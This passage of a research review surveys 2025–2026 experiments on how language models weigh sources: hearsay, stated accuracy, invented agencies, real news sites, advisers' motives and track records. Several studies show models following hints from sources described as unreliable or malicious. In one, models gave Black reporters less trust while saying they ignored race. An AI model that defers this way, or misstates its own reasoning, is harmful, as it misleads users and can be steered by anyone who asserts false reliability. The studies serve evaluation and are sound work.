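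The statistical test compared each wording's average rank across models with the average rank expected from random shuffling. A significant result therefore shows that a wording was consistently more or less persuasive than the others, but not by how much. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the false claims less often. In Gemma 3 and the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, the differences between kinds of wording tended to grow with model size. This may be because larger models are more sensitive to the stated support, but they could equally be more sensitive to tone. Because every claim was false, the experiment can't show whether an appeal to authority helps a model accept a correction it should accept.

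### Fact or hearsay

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how much the wording used to introduce new information changes the probability a model gives a hypothesis. Each item has a short description of a scene, a hypothesis about it, and an extra sentence that makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water festival nearby should weaken that conclusion. The extra sentence was presented either as fact ("Here is something else you learned") or as hearsay ("Someone said that"), and the model stated the probability of the hypothesis as a percentage.

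When the extra sentences were stated as fact, they moved probabilities in the expected direction by an average of 18.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 20.0 for OLMo-2-7B and 25.3 for gpt-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model that Jhang ran inside the company's Codex program. When they were presented as hearsay, the shifts were smaller by 2.0, 4.8 and 5.4 points respectively. The study covers 15 set-ups, some of which use the same model. Hearsay had a reliably smaller effect in 13 of them, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B.

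In principle, a reader should discount a claim that might be wrong, and a simple calculation indicates by how much. Suppose the probability of rain is 90%, but would be 40% if there were certainly a festival. If the reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the person who mentioned the festival is right, the probability of rain should be about 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%. It falls by 40 points instead of 50, a discount of a fifth, which matches the reader's 20% doubt about the speaker. The discount for gpt-6.1-sol was also about a fifth, which would be right for a reader who trusts an anonymous remark about an everyday scene roughly 80% of the time. That level of trust isn't unreasonable. Jhang makes no claim about the right size of the discount, because the annotators judged only the direction of each sentence's effect.

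Hearsay reduced the effects unevenly, though. For OLMo-2, it cut the effect of strengthening sentences from 14.4 points to 4.7 but left the effect of weakening sentences at about 26. For gpt-6.1-sol, most of the reduction was in the effect of weakening sentences, which fell from 24.7 points to 16.5. Movements in the wrong direction also increased, from 16.3% to 22.1% in OLMo-2 and from 9.2% to 11.7% in gpt-6.1-sol. Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of movement as well as its size. Part of the increase in wrong-direction movements could be mechanical, because if the average movement shrinks and the random variation between answers stays the same, more answers will end up on the wrong side of zero.

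Another problem with stated probabilities is that models often start near one end of the scale. If a model gives a hypothesis 100% before it reads a strengthening sentence, it can't go any higher, and an experimenter can't tell whether the sentence would have raised a lower starting probability. About 30% of Qwen3-8B's direct answers were at most 5% or at least 95%, as were 42% of OLMo-2's and 25% of gpt-6.1-sol's. Jhang's main measure is half the gap between the probability after the strengthening sentence and the probability after the weakening one. The starting probability cancels out of this measure, but the probability after the strengthening sentence still can't exceed 100%.

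No evidence can lower a prior of 100%, taken literally, just as none can raise a prior of zero. If a model reports 100% and then 60% after a weakening sentence, the first figure was a loose way of expressing high confidence, and Bayes's theorem can't be applied to it as it stands.

Jhang tried to get around this by asking for five estimates with weights and taking their weighted average. Extreme answers fell sharply, to 4% for Qwen3-8B, 5% for OLMo-2 and 14% for gpt-6.1-sol. But the movement that the method was meant to reveal also shrank, by 7.9 points for Qwen3-8B, 13.7 points (about two thirds) for OLMo-2 and 2.5 points for gpt-6.1-sol.

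### A stated accuracy

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) stated the source's reliability as a percentage, which a hint like "someone said" leaves open. They gave four models multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, first without a hint and then with a sentence such as "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option B", where B was wrong. The stated figure was 20%, 50% or 90%, and the hint named the same wrong option each time. The models had to reply with a single letter and did no extended reasoning. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that each model abandoned for the option in the hint.

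| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Gemma and Claude clearly used the stated percentage. Gemma followed the hint more often at each step up, while Claude treated 20% and 50% alike and responded only to 90%. GPT-5.4 and Qwen barely reacted to the percentage and differed mainly in how often they followed any hint at all. GPT-5.4 hardly distinguished a source that is usually right from one that is usually wrong, although it would look like the most robust of the four models if only the 90% hint were considered.

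The smallest rates may be noise. Ravikiran and Vohra included a control prompt with an irrelevant sentence but did not report how often models switched to the same wrong option after seeing it. The rates also seem to be based on fewer questions than the design describes, because the confidence intervals are wide. Gemma answered 59.4% of 5,000 questions correctly without a hint, so nearly 3,000 questions should count toward its rates. Yet the interval around its 58.6% rate runs from 52.9% to 64.0%, about as wide as 300 questions would give, and the paper doesn't report the counts. Gemma's and Claude's jumps at 90% are too large to be due to chance, even with only 300 questions.

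Ravikiran and Vohra warn that a model can respond to a source's stated reliability without being calibrated. Given what the model was told, a source that is 90% reliable is real evidence, even though the experimenters knew it was wrong this time. Without a standard for how much the stated reliability should have influenced the model, their results can't establish whether it deferred too much.

### How far the number should move a model

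Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, supply such a standard for questions with four options. Suppose a predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It names option D. If D is correct, the chance of this was r. If some other option is correct, D was one of three possible mistakes, so the chance was (1 − r)/3. The likelihood ratio is therefore

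$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}=\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

and the log-odds of D should change by the natural logarithm of this ratio, whatever they were before. A predictor with 95% accuracy has a ratio of 57, compared with 19 for a yes-or-no source of the same accuracy, because it had three ways of being wrong and each was individually unlikely. At 25% the ratio is 3 × 0.25/0.75 = 1. Such a predictor does no better than guessing, and its choice should change nothing. Below 25% the ratio is less than 1, so a prediction of D is evidence against D. At 0% it rules D out.

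The same reasoning helps with the audit, where some questions had eight or more options. With k options, the 3 becomes k − 1. Suppose a reasoner gives its own answer a probability c and divides the rest equally among the other options. When the source names one of those, the odds of that option against the reasoner's own answer become

$$\frac{(1-c)/(k-1)}{c}\times\frac{(k-1)\,r}{1-r}=\frac{1-c}{c}\times\frac{r}{1-r}$$

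The number of options cancels, and the reasoner should switch exactly when r is greater than c. By this rule, Gemma's rate of 58.6% for the 90% source would be right if Gemma had been less than 90% confident in 58.6% of its correct answers. The audit didn't measure confidence, but the four models answered only 43% to 59% of the questions correctly without a hint, so some of their correct answers were probably close to guesses. A reasoner should almost never switch for a source with 20% accuracy, because the reasoner's preferred answer will rarely have a probability below 20%, so Qwen's rate of 27.3% for that source is hard to justify.

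Guo and colleagues tested their standard on two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, with 200 questions each. The prompt described the predictor exactly as in the derivation, including how it chose when it was wrong, and gave its accuracy as one of nine values from 0% to 100%. Each model answered each question at least 200 times, reasoning before every answer. To avoid asking the model for a percentage, they used the share of answers that went to an option as its probability. The named option was correct in just over 40% of the questions, and without a hint it received about 49% of each model's answers.

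The table gives the average change in log-odds for seven of the nine values. The figure in brackets is the accuracy at which that change would have been right, found by solving the formula for r.

| Stated accuracy | Correct change | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 (71%) | +1.72 (65%) |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 (81%) | +1.52 (60%) |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 (83%) | +1.59 (62%) |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 (86%) | +1.61 (63%) |
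| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 (90%) | +1.68 (64%) |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 (95%) | +1.91 (69%) |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 (96%) | +2.10 (73%) |

Gemma reacted to every predictor as if it were right 60% to 73% of the time. Qwen reacted more to the stated accuracy but still treated a predictor that is never right as one that is right 71% of the time. As stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the correct change grows by 5.89, but Qwen's grew by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Qwen's change was almost exactly correct at 95%, so an experiment that tested only that value would have found it almost perfectly calibrated.

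With 200 samples, the method can measure log-odds only up to about 6, so the figures for the most accurate predictors are probably somewhat too low. This makes the models look less sensitive than they are, but it can't produce a positive change at 25% or 0%.

Tracking the stated reliability can't make a model choose the named option more often at 25% or 0%. At 25%, the predictor names D equally often whether D is right or wrong, so a reasoner who accepts the description learns nothing from the prediction. At 0%, the reasoner learns that D is wrong. Yet the share of Qwen's answers that went to the named option rose from 49% to 79% when the predictor was described as never right. Whatever caused that increase would also have affected the answers at 95%, where its effect is easy to mistake for justified trust.

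### What else could cause the shift

The simplest candidate explanation, that naming an option makes a model more likely to choose it, is not enough on its own. Guo and colleagues tested something close to it with the hint "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)". This hint names the option just as prominently, yet both models moved away from that option, by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models responded correctly to a plain "not", but they didn't treat a prediction from a source that is always wrong as equivalent evidence against an option.

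Some models seem to take the hint as an instruction. When the hint came from "A malicious actor trying to mislead you", both models still moved toward the named option, though only by about 0.44. In one of these cases Qwen wrote "It is an instruction to me" in its reasoning and chose the option. In another it reasoned that the suggestion must be a lie and chose something else. A warning not to rely on a retrieved excerpt reduced the excerpt's effect by 1.0 to 2.0 but left it between about 1.0 and 2.1. A model might also assume that a user wouldn't mention a useless predictor. People make such assumptions in conversation, but nobody has tested this explanation on these prompts.

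Training may also contribute. Guo and colleagues taught a very small model to ignore an uninformative source and to move by 1 in log-odds for another source, which was right about 47.5% of the time. They then rewarded the model for choosing whatever option either source named, with a penalty for straying from its earlier behavior. In theory, the best response to this reward is to add the same amount to the log-odds of every hinted option. After this training, the model followed the uninformative source too, though it still followed the informative one more. The two real models show the same combination of a general push toward the hint and a smaller response to its quality. Guo and colleagues present this mechanism only as a possibility. They had no access to the real models' training, and they chose which stage of the small model's training to analyze because its curves at that stage resembled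 those of the real models.

The remaining explanation is that these models are too small to use percentages well. Both followed a predictor more when its stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%. The much larger Gemma in the audit reacted strongly to the stated number, which suggests that size may help, although that experiment also differed in its questions and in not allowing extended reasoning.

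The two experiments also measured different things. If a wrong option starts at 5%, an increase of 1.59 in its log-odds takes it to about 21%, and the model's preferred answer stays the same. The large Gemma changed only 1.3% of its correct answers in response to the 20% source, but the wrong option could still have become more likely on many questions where its answer stayed the same. Detecting this would require the kind of repeated sampling that Guo and colleagues used, which they limited to small models because of the cost.

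### What a stated number can show

A model cannot check a stated accuracy or a professor's title, so some doubt about the number is reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in five chance that the description is worthless and the hint is a random choice among the four options. For a stated accuracy of 95%, the likelihood ratio falls from 57 to about 13. For 5%, it rises from 0.16 to about 0.30. The correct change in log-odds between the two shrinks from 5.9 to 3.8, so a model that responds weakly to the number could be acting cautiously. At 25%, however, the ratio is still exactly 1, and below 25% a hint still counts against the option it names.

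A reader could justify a positive change at 25% only by assuming that the source is better than described. Qwen's change would be right if the predictor were really 83% accurate. A reader could have grounds for such an assumption in some settings, but it would then be relying on its own estimate rather than the stated one.

The change in a model's response as a source's stated accuracy rises is more informative than its response at any one value. The most useful values are those at or below chance, because general deference and justified trust predict opposite or nearly opposite responses there. Both predict that the model will accept claims from sources described as highly accurate, so an experiment that tests only those sources can't distinguish them.

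Even a perfect score would leave a large part of the question open, because the stated number tests only the last step of the reasoning, from a known reliability to a change in belief. The participants in Schulz and colleagues' experiment had to work out for themselves how accurate each news station was, and a model outside the laboratory usually has to do the same from a name, a web address or the content of the message. Whoever writes the prompt also chooses the number, and a user who wants a false claim accepted can type 99%. A model that applied 3r/(1 − r) exactly, without doubting r, would therefore be very easy to mislead.

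## Experiments that vary who the source is

When a prompt names a source without giving its accuracy, the model has to estimate it. The model might use evidence in the prompt, such as the source's past answers or its motive for making the claim. Or it might rely on the source's reputation in the training text, where writers cite government agencies with more confidence than they cite strangers. A deserved reputation is good evidence, so both methods often give the same answer. They differ when the source is unknown, when its reputation is wrong, or when the prompt contains better evidence than the reputation.

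Guo and colleagues ran a simple version of this experiment, in which the suggested answer came from a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog. They tested three small models, Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B, each on 800 pairs of a question and a suggested option. In all three models, the professor raised the log-odds of the suggested option most, and the friend's and the dog's effects were nearly equal. In one case, SmolLM3's reasoning included the conclusion that the user was probably not an expert but the dog was.

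The models may have taken the dog as the user's joking way of offering a guess, which would make it about as credible as the friend. But much of the response depended little on the speaker. The dog and the friend tended to move a model most on the same questions, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89.

### Invented agencies, newspapers and people

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studies which sources models prefer, using invented facts and sources so that stored knowledge doesn't interfere. In one example, two tables describe a woman named Sarah Kim and agree on everything except her date of birth. One comes from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the other has no source. The model must choose between the two dates. The researchers built 7,440 such pairs and tested 13 open-weight models on them, using four kinds of source: government agencies, newspapers, private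 individuals and social media users.

They measured preference as a change in probability. Let C be the prompt with two unattributed tables, and C′ the same prompt with sources named. The preference for the source of table A over the source of table B is

$$SP = P(A\mid C')-P(A\mid C)$$

If a model assigns A's answer a probability of 50% without sources and 70% with them, its preference for source A is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any tendency to choose that answer regardless of source. Many models also favored options based on their position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

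All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Eleven ranked government and newspapers above private individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. Models also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

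No model had encountered the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights before, so the preference must come from what models learned about sources of that kind. That preference could be sensible, because real civil registries keep records of births. The researchers matched each agency to its subject, which gave government sources an advantage in relevance as well as status. A reasoner concerned with reliability would favor the registry more strongly on a date of birth than on hair color, which the tables also list, but an average over all attributes can't show whether the models did so.

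Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the model's stated preference was for the same source it favored when the two conflicted, but was significantly stronger. In 38, the stated preference was for the other source. The models also agreed with each other more when asked directly than when they had to resolve a conflict. A model's credibility ratings therefore don't reliably predict which source it will follow.

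### Saying it twice

These preferences were easy to overturn. The researchers set a government table against social media tables that agreed with each other, and measured how much the preference changed compared with when each side had one table.

| Social media side of the conflict | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two users named above one table | 6.2 |
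| One user, with the table printed twice | 30.0 |

An ideal reasoner would treat the first two cases alike, because each has two users making the same claim, and would ignore the repetition in the third. The models instead responded mainly to how many times the table appeared. Every model favored the social media side in both cases where the table appeared twice, but the models still preferred the government when the two users shared one table. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

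Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues kept a frozen copy of Gemma-3-4B, f_t, and trained another copy, f_s, to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}=0.2\,D_{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\big)+0.8\,D_{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\big)$$

Here U is a prompt with one copy of each table, and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. The first term keeps the trained model's answers to U close to the frozen model's. The second term penalizes the trained model when its answer to R differs from the frozen model's answer to U.

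The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media users. When a government table was compared with an unsourced one, the training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to about 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. In the comparison between government and social media, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The original preference for the government in that comparison was only 3.4 points, so this small model had barely distinguished the two sources to begin with.

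This remedy teaches a model to ignore a repeated document, which is useful against anyone who floods a search index with copies. It doesn't teach the model how much weight to give a second, independent source. It also preserves the model's original preferences among sources, whether or not they are justified.

### Real news sites

Invented sources have no true reliability, so experiments with them can't test whether a model trusts the right ones. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Learn2Discern benchmark, which is built around 132 real news sites. The sites' reliability scores combine ratings from several organizations. The researchers chose equal numbers of more and less reliable sites at each of three levels of popularity, to separate the effect of reliability from that of popularity.

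They asked the model a question with a numerical answer, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. They then multiplied the true answer by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, told the model that one of the sites gave the resulting figure, and asked again. Over nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models, they recorded how far the answer moved. *Source discernment* is the rank correlation between how far the answer moved and how reliable the site was. It runs from −1 to 1, and a model that ignored reliability would score zero.

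The scores ranged from 0.019 to 0.06. When two sites gave the same figure for the same question, models moved their answers further for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, barely above chance. This measure counts ties as half, which keeps it close to 50% because models kept their original answer in about 48% of trials. Even so, the effect of reliability was tiny. Popularity had a larger effect, with an overall correlation of 0.07 compared with 0.03 for reliability.

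A model might score badly because it misjudges the sites, or because it judges them well but doesn't act on its judgment. Ashkinaze and colleagues separated these failures with a prompt that asked the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before revising its answer. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the external scores, so the models could partly distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones. The size of their revisions correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but at only 0.089 with the external scores. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that both failures occur, because the ratings were only moderately accurate and the models only partly applied them.

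The correlation of 0.46 probably overstates how well the models weigh a source's reliability. The same prompt included an instruction to "update significantly" for highly reliable sources, so the correlation partly measures whether the models followed that instruction. They also rated the site after reading its claim, so an absurd claim could have lowered both the rating and the size of the revision. That would produce a correlation even if the rating had no influence on the revision.

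Another prompt asked for explicit Bayesian updating. It described the model's previous answer as its prior belief and the site's reliability as the strength of the new evidence, and told the model to update more for more reliable sources. This improved source discernment, but the models changed their answers too much overall and abandoned correct answers more often. This may be partly because the prompt gave the model's previous answer, such as 62, but did not include its confidence in that answer or ask the model to state it. The prompt therefore gave the model no reason to hold on to a well-known fact more firmly than a guess.

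The models may have been right to discount the source's name, since they had only the user's word that the site made the claim. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini that they had searched the web and verified the claim's source, or had found the claim in a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.002 and 0.037. With 2,000 trials per condition, the margin of error was about 0.04, so the test rules out only a large improvement.

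Larger and newer models were better at keeping correct answers and at shifting their answers more for claims closer to the truth. They weren't consistently better at distinguishing sources. GPT-5 scored 0.032 on this, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.06. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model judge whether a number is plausible, but judging a site requires specific knowledge that training may not supply. GPT-5 was among the newest models they tested, so current models may do better.

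### Who gains from the advice

A source's motive can change from one claim to the next, so a model can't judge each claim by the source's reputation alone. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a game in which two players estimate how many more blue dots than yellow ones an image contains. The same model played both parts. The second player had harder images and, after making a first guess, saw a number from the first player. The prompt described this number either as advice or as the first player's own answer, which the second player had secretly observed. Advice may be an attempt to mislead, especially if the players are competing, but this is less likely for an answer the first player didn't mean to share.

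GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further toward the observed answer than toward the advice, and further when the players shared a reward than when they competed. People follow the same pattern, moving 34% of the way toward advice and 37% toward an observed answer. Reasoning step by step made the models more trusting, and they moved more than 60% of the way in three of four cases.

For a finer test, Wu and colleagues used the stories about credit cards, houses and medical treatment from the human experiments on motives. They fitted the formula from that work to each model's ratings of the advisers' benevolence and incentives, and compared its predictions with how much each recommendation influenced the model. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B. It was about 0.7 for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini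 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when the advice was addressed to the model itself, but −0.14 when the model was helping a user who had received the advice.

These correlations show that several models discounted advice more when the adviser had more to gain. The discounts may still have been the wrong size, because a model whose discounts were all half as large as they should be could have a perfect correlation. The correlations also don't rule out the cruder rule, benevolence minus incentive, which fitted people's judgments in these stories about as well as the formula did.

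The fit almost vanished on realistic material. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three models to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel benefited. Correlations with the formula ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's "intentions and incentives" raised the correlation for all 12 combinations of model and prompt, significantly for eight of them, but the highest was only 0.31.

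Distraction is part of the explanation, since with the added sentence the formula generally fitted better for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest. But the advertisements also differ less in motive than the stories do, because every sponsored channel is paid, while some advisers in the credit-card story earn nothing. If a model rates most channels similarly, the formula has little variation to predict. Six of the 24 correlations in the comparison of transcript lengths are zero to at least 14 decimal places, which typically means that one of the sets of numbers didn't vary. The YouTube result therefore shows weak sensitivity to motives in advertisements, but it exaggerates the contrast with the stories.

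### A source with a record

A record of past answers gives a model the best chance to infer a source's reliability, provided the source has no existing reputation. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) invented a village where two people, Oren and Teo, forecast the river's level every week. The prompt included 20 forecasts by each and their outcomes. One forecaster was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10, which is no better than a coin toss. Six models then estimated the probability that further claims were true, each endorsed by one of the forecasters.

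Some claims were new river forecasts. Others gave either a natural or a spiritual explanation for an event in the village, such as a recurring fever blamed on conditions in the goat pens or on spirits of the burial ground. The table shows how many more points of credence each model gave a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it. In the last column, the model answered as a lifelong resident of a village where people believe spirits exist.

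| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause | Spiritual cause, as resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

The first column can be compared with a rough standard. If both river levels are equally likely beforehand, a reasoner should give a forecast about a 90% chance of being right when the better forecaster makes it and 50% when the other does. That 40-point gap shrinks to about 36 if the reasoner allows for the small number of weeks in the record. Sonnet and Qwen came close to this, while GPT-5 and Llama gave the record too little weight.

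No such standard exists for the fever, though a good record on rivers is weaker evidence about goat pens than about rivers. But GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the record as much weight on natural causes as on new forecasts. Llama gave it little weight on anything except forecasts. The record hardly changed any model's belief in spiritual causes, perhaps because the models treated it as irrelevant or because they gave those claims so little credence that an endorsement couldn't move them far.

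The resident version helps to separate these explanations because it raised the starting credence of spiritual claims from at most 7% to between 26% and 63%. In Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, the record added only 5 to 9 points to spiritual claims, compared with 25 or 26 to natural ones, which suggests that these models treated the record as irrelevant to spiritual claims. In Qwen, it added about as much to spiritual claims as to natural ones, so the low starting credence probably explains Qwen's result in the original version. However, the resident version had only one response per prompt, and it may have changed whom the model was imitating as well as which claims it treated as plausible.

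Guan also varied how the better forecaster claimed to know the river. When the forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, every model gave the forecaster's endorsements less weight on natural causes, by about 5 to 18 points. Some discount is reasonable, because someone who misunderstands their own method may be a poor judge of what causes a fever, even if the method works. This forecaster's method must work, since a person guessing at random would get 18 or more right out of 20 only about once in 5,000 tries. In Haiku and Qwen, an appeal to intuition reduced that weight at least as much, so these two models may have been reacting to a method that nobody could check rather than to spirits.

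A record can also override a model's first impression of a source. In an experiment by Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, someone draws a chip from one of two urns and reports its color. A share p of the chips in the red urn are red, and the same share in the blue urn are blue. If the reporter tells the truth with probability q, a report of red has a likelihood ratio of

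$$\frac{(1-p)+q(2p-1)}{p-q(2p-1)}$$

in favor of the red urn. With p and q both at 0.8, this is about 2.1, enough to raise an even chance to 68%. At q = 0.5 the ratio is 1 and the report is worthless. The reporters told the truth 80% of the time, but the models didn't know this and had to estimate q from a short description.

The models answered 0.5 in 13% of sessions when the prompt described the reporter only as another participant, 17% when it described a white elementary-school boy, and 77% when it described a Black elementary-school boy. They typically wrote that they weren't using race or age in the assessment. But a model that ignores race should give the same estimate as for an undescribed participant, which was usually not 0.5. An answer of 0.5 gives the report no weight. A warning that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled how often the models answered 0.5.

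In another version, the game lasted 12 rounds, and the model learned after each round whether the report had been true. In four of five configurations, the difference in trust between Black and white reporters with identical records fell below 0.02 by the last rounds. By then, the reporter's description barely affected the model's trust in these configurations, though its estimates could still have been wrong for both groups.

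### Inference or reputation

The models must have used the log to judge Oren and Teo, because the names have no prior reputation and Guan swapped which of them had the better record. The motive stories also suggest that models infer how far to trust a source, because the same neighbor or friend became less persuasive as the bonus grew. Arnold and colleagues found evidence that models can learn from outcomes after a description has led them to a bad starting estimate. In all these cases, the evidence about the source was short and explicit.

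The best evidence for an effect of reputation comes from another of Guan's experiments, which attributed obscure New Age statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had found the scientist more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. The six models were each tested both as themselves and in the role of human participants. They favored the spiritual leader in ten of these 12 cases and treated the two speakers about equally in the other two. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models favored the scientist in ten of 12 cases. Both versions were meaningless, so no speaker could have been a reliable source on them. The models seem to have matched each speaker to the kind of language such speakers use. Guan suggests that they learned these associations from training text, and that later training to treat religion with respect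 could also contribute.

The news-site results also fit the reputation explanation better. A popular site appears often in training text whether or not it is accurate, and popularity influenced the models more than reliability did. But both effects were small, and popularity is some evidence of reliability when a reasoner knows little else about a site.

The ranking of invented agencies, newspapers and individuals fits either explanation. A model could have learned that registries tend to be right about births and reasonably applied that to an invented registry, or it could have learned only that people defer to registries. The effect of repetition is evidence against the idea that the model carefully weighs who said what. But it doesn't support the reputation explanation, because the government agency's reputation was the same when the table that contradicted it appeared twice.

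*Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) tested whether a source's trustworthiness affects the choice between two Turkish past-tense endings. People in the study used the ending that expresses more commitment to a claim more often when the source was trustworthy. Several models showed the same tendency, but no single model's effect remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Many of the models were also near chance at matching the endings to their intended uses, so the result may reflect weak Turkish more than insensitivity to sources.

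Models can therefore infer reliability from a clear record, but they don't reliably look for such evidence when a prompt gives only a source's name. None of these experiments paired a strong reputation with a poor record. A test using a government registry that was wrong in 10 of its last 20 entries would show whether a model relies more on reputation or on record.

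## Whether models use the warning signs they can detect

Some claims contain warning signs, so a model could doubt them without knowing anything about the source. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested models on claims whose statistics could not be right. In one task, a model reviewed such a claim in isolation, and in the other it weighed the claim against three other sources. Comparing the two tasks shows whether a model that can find an error also trusts the claim less because of it.

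### An impossible interval

In the second task, the model read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, and then gave its own estimate. In the venture-capital version, an investment team wants to know what share of a start-up's customers stay with it. A senior partner and a customer both say 45%, and a bank says 48%. The team's analyst says 75%, based on 18 months of data from 2,400 accounts.

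Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's pull with the *Source Preference Index*:

$$\text{SPI}=\frac{\hat y-c}{a-c}$$

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other three. A model that ignores the analyst scores 0, and one that adopts the analyst's figure scores 1. In this example a is 75% and c is 46%, so an estimate of 60% scores (60 − 46)/(75 − 46), or about 0.48.

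The analyst's message gave a bare figure, described a sensible method, or described an unsuitable method in technical jargon. The sensible method came with no statistics, valid statistics (a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%) or impossible statistics (a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%).

A confidence interval shows how far off an estimate could be because of chance in the sample. For a proportion p in a sample of n, it extends about 1.96√(p(1−p)/n) on either side of the estimate. With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, that is 1.7 percentage points, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is only 0.06 percentage points wide, or fewer than two of the 2,400 accounts, and an interval that narrow would require about eight million accounts.

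The other two versions had subtler flaws. In the marketing version, the analyst compared sales in seven regions with an advertising campaign and seven without. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven of the 14 regions, so a test that compares the actual choice with all the others can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst reported 0.00003. In the public-health version, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater data and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling for such noisy measurements at about 0.75 but also cite published correlations of up to 0.87, so 0.97 is highly suspicious but not strictly impossible.

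### Finding the flaw and discounting it

When asked to review the claim on its own, all six models criticized every version, including the valid ones. Pradhan and Goley therefore counted a flaw as detected only if the review named it. The table compares these detection rates with the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the model's estimate. The shares are averages over the six models. Equal weighting would give each source 25%.

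| Version | Reviews that named the flaw | Share with no statistics | Share with valid statistics | Share with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | 95–100% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Public health | 20–97% | 65% | 74% | 79% |
| Marketing | 0–23% | 64% | 77% | 79% |

Pradhan and Goley's main result, which pools the three versions, is that when the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding impossible statistics to the description of the method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. They conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources.

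The separate versions support that conclusion to different degrees. In the marketing version, the models mostly couldn't find the flaw even when they looked for it, so they had detected no warning sign they could ignore. In the venture-capital version, where they nearly always found it, the impossible interval added much less influence than the valid one. It added none for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which matches how Pradhan and Goley say a rational agent should treat impossible statistics. When asked to name the most credible source, Opus chose the lone analyst in 98% of cases with the valid interval and 52% with the impossible one.

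The best evidence that models can detect a warning sign without using it comes from public health. Five of the six models named the flaw in at least 75% of reviews, yet all six gave the analyst more influence with the suspicious correlation than with the ordinary one. They seem to have treated the higher correlation as a sign of a better study.

The models also sometimes noticed the problem in their written reasoning but did not act on it. In the venture-capital version, the five models whose reasoning was available questioned the impossible figures in 12% to 29% of cases, but still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of those cases. Sonnet called one interval "suspiciously tight" but gave the analyst significant weight anyway. It estimated 52% to 55% when the analyst said 49% and the others averaged 82%, an SPI between 0.8 and 0.9.

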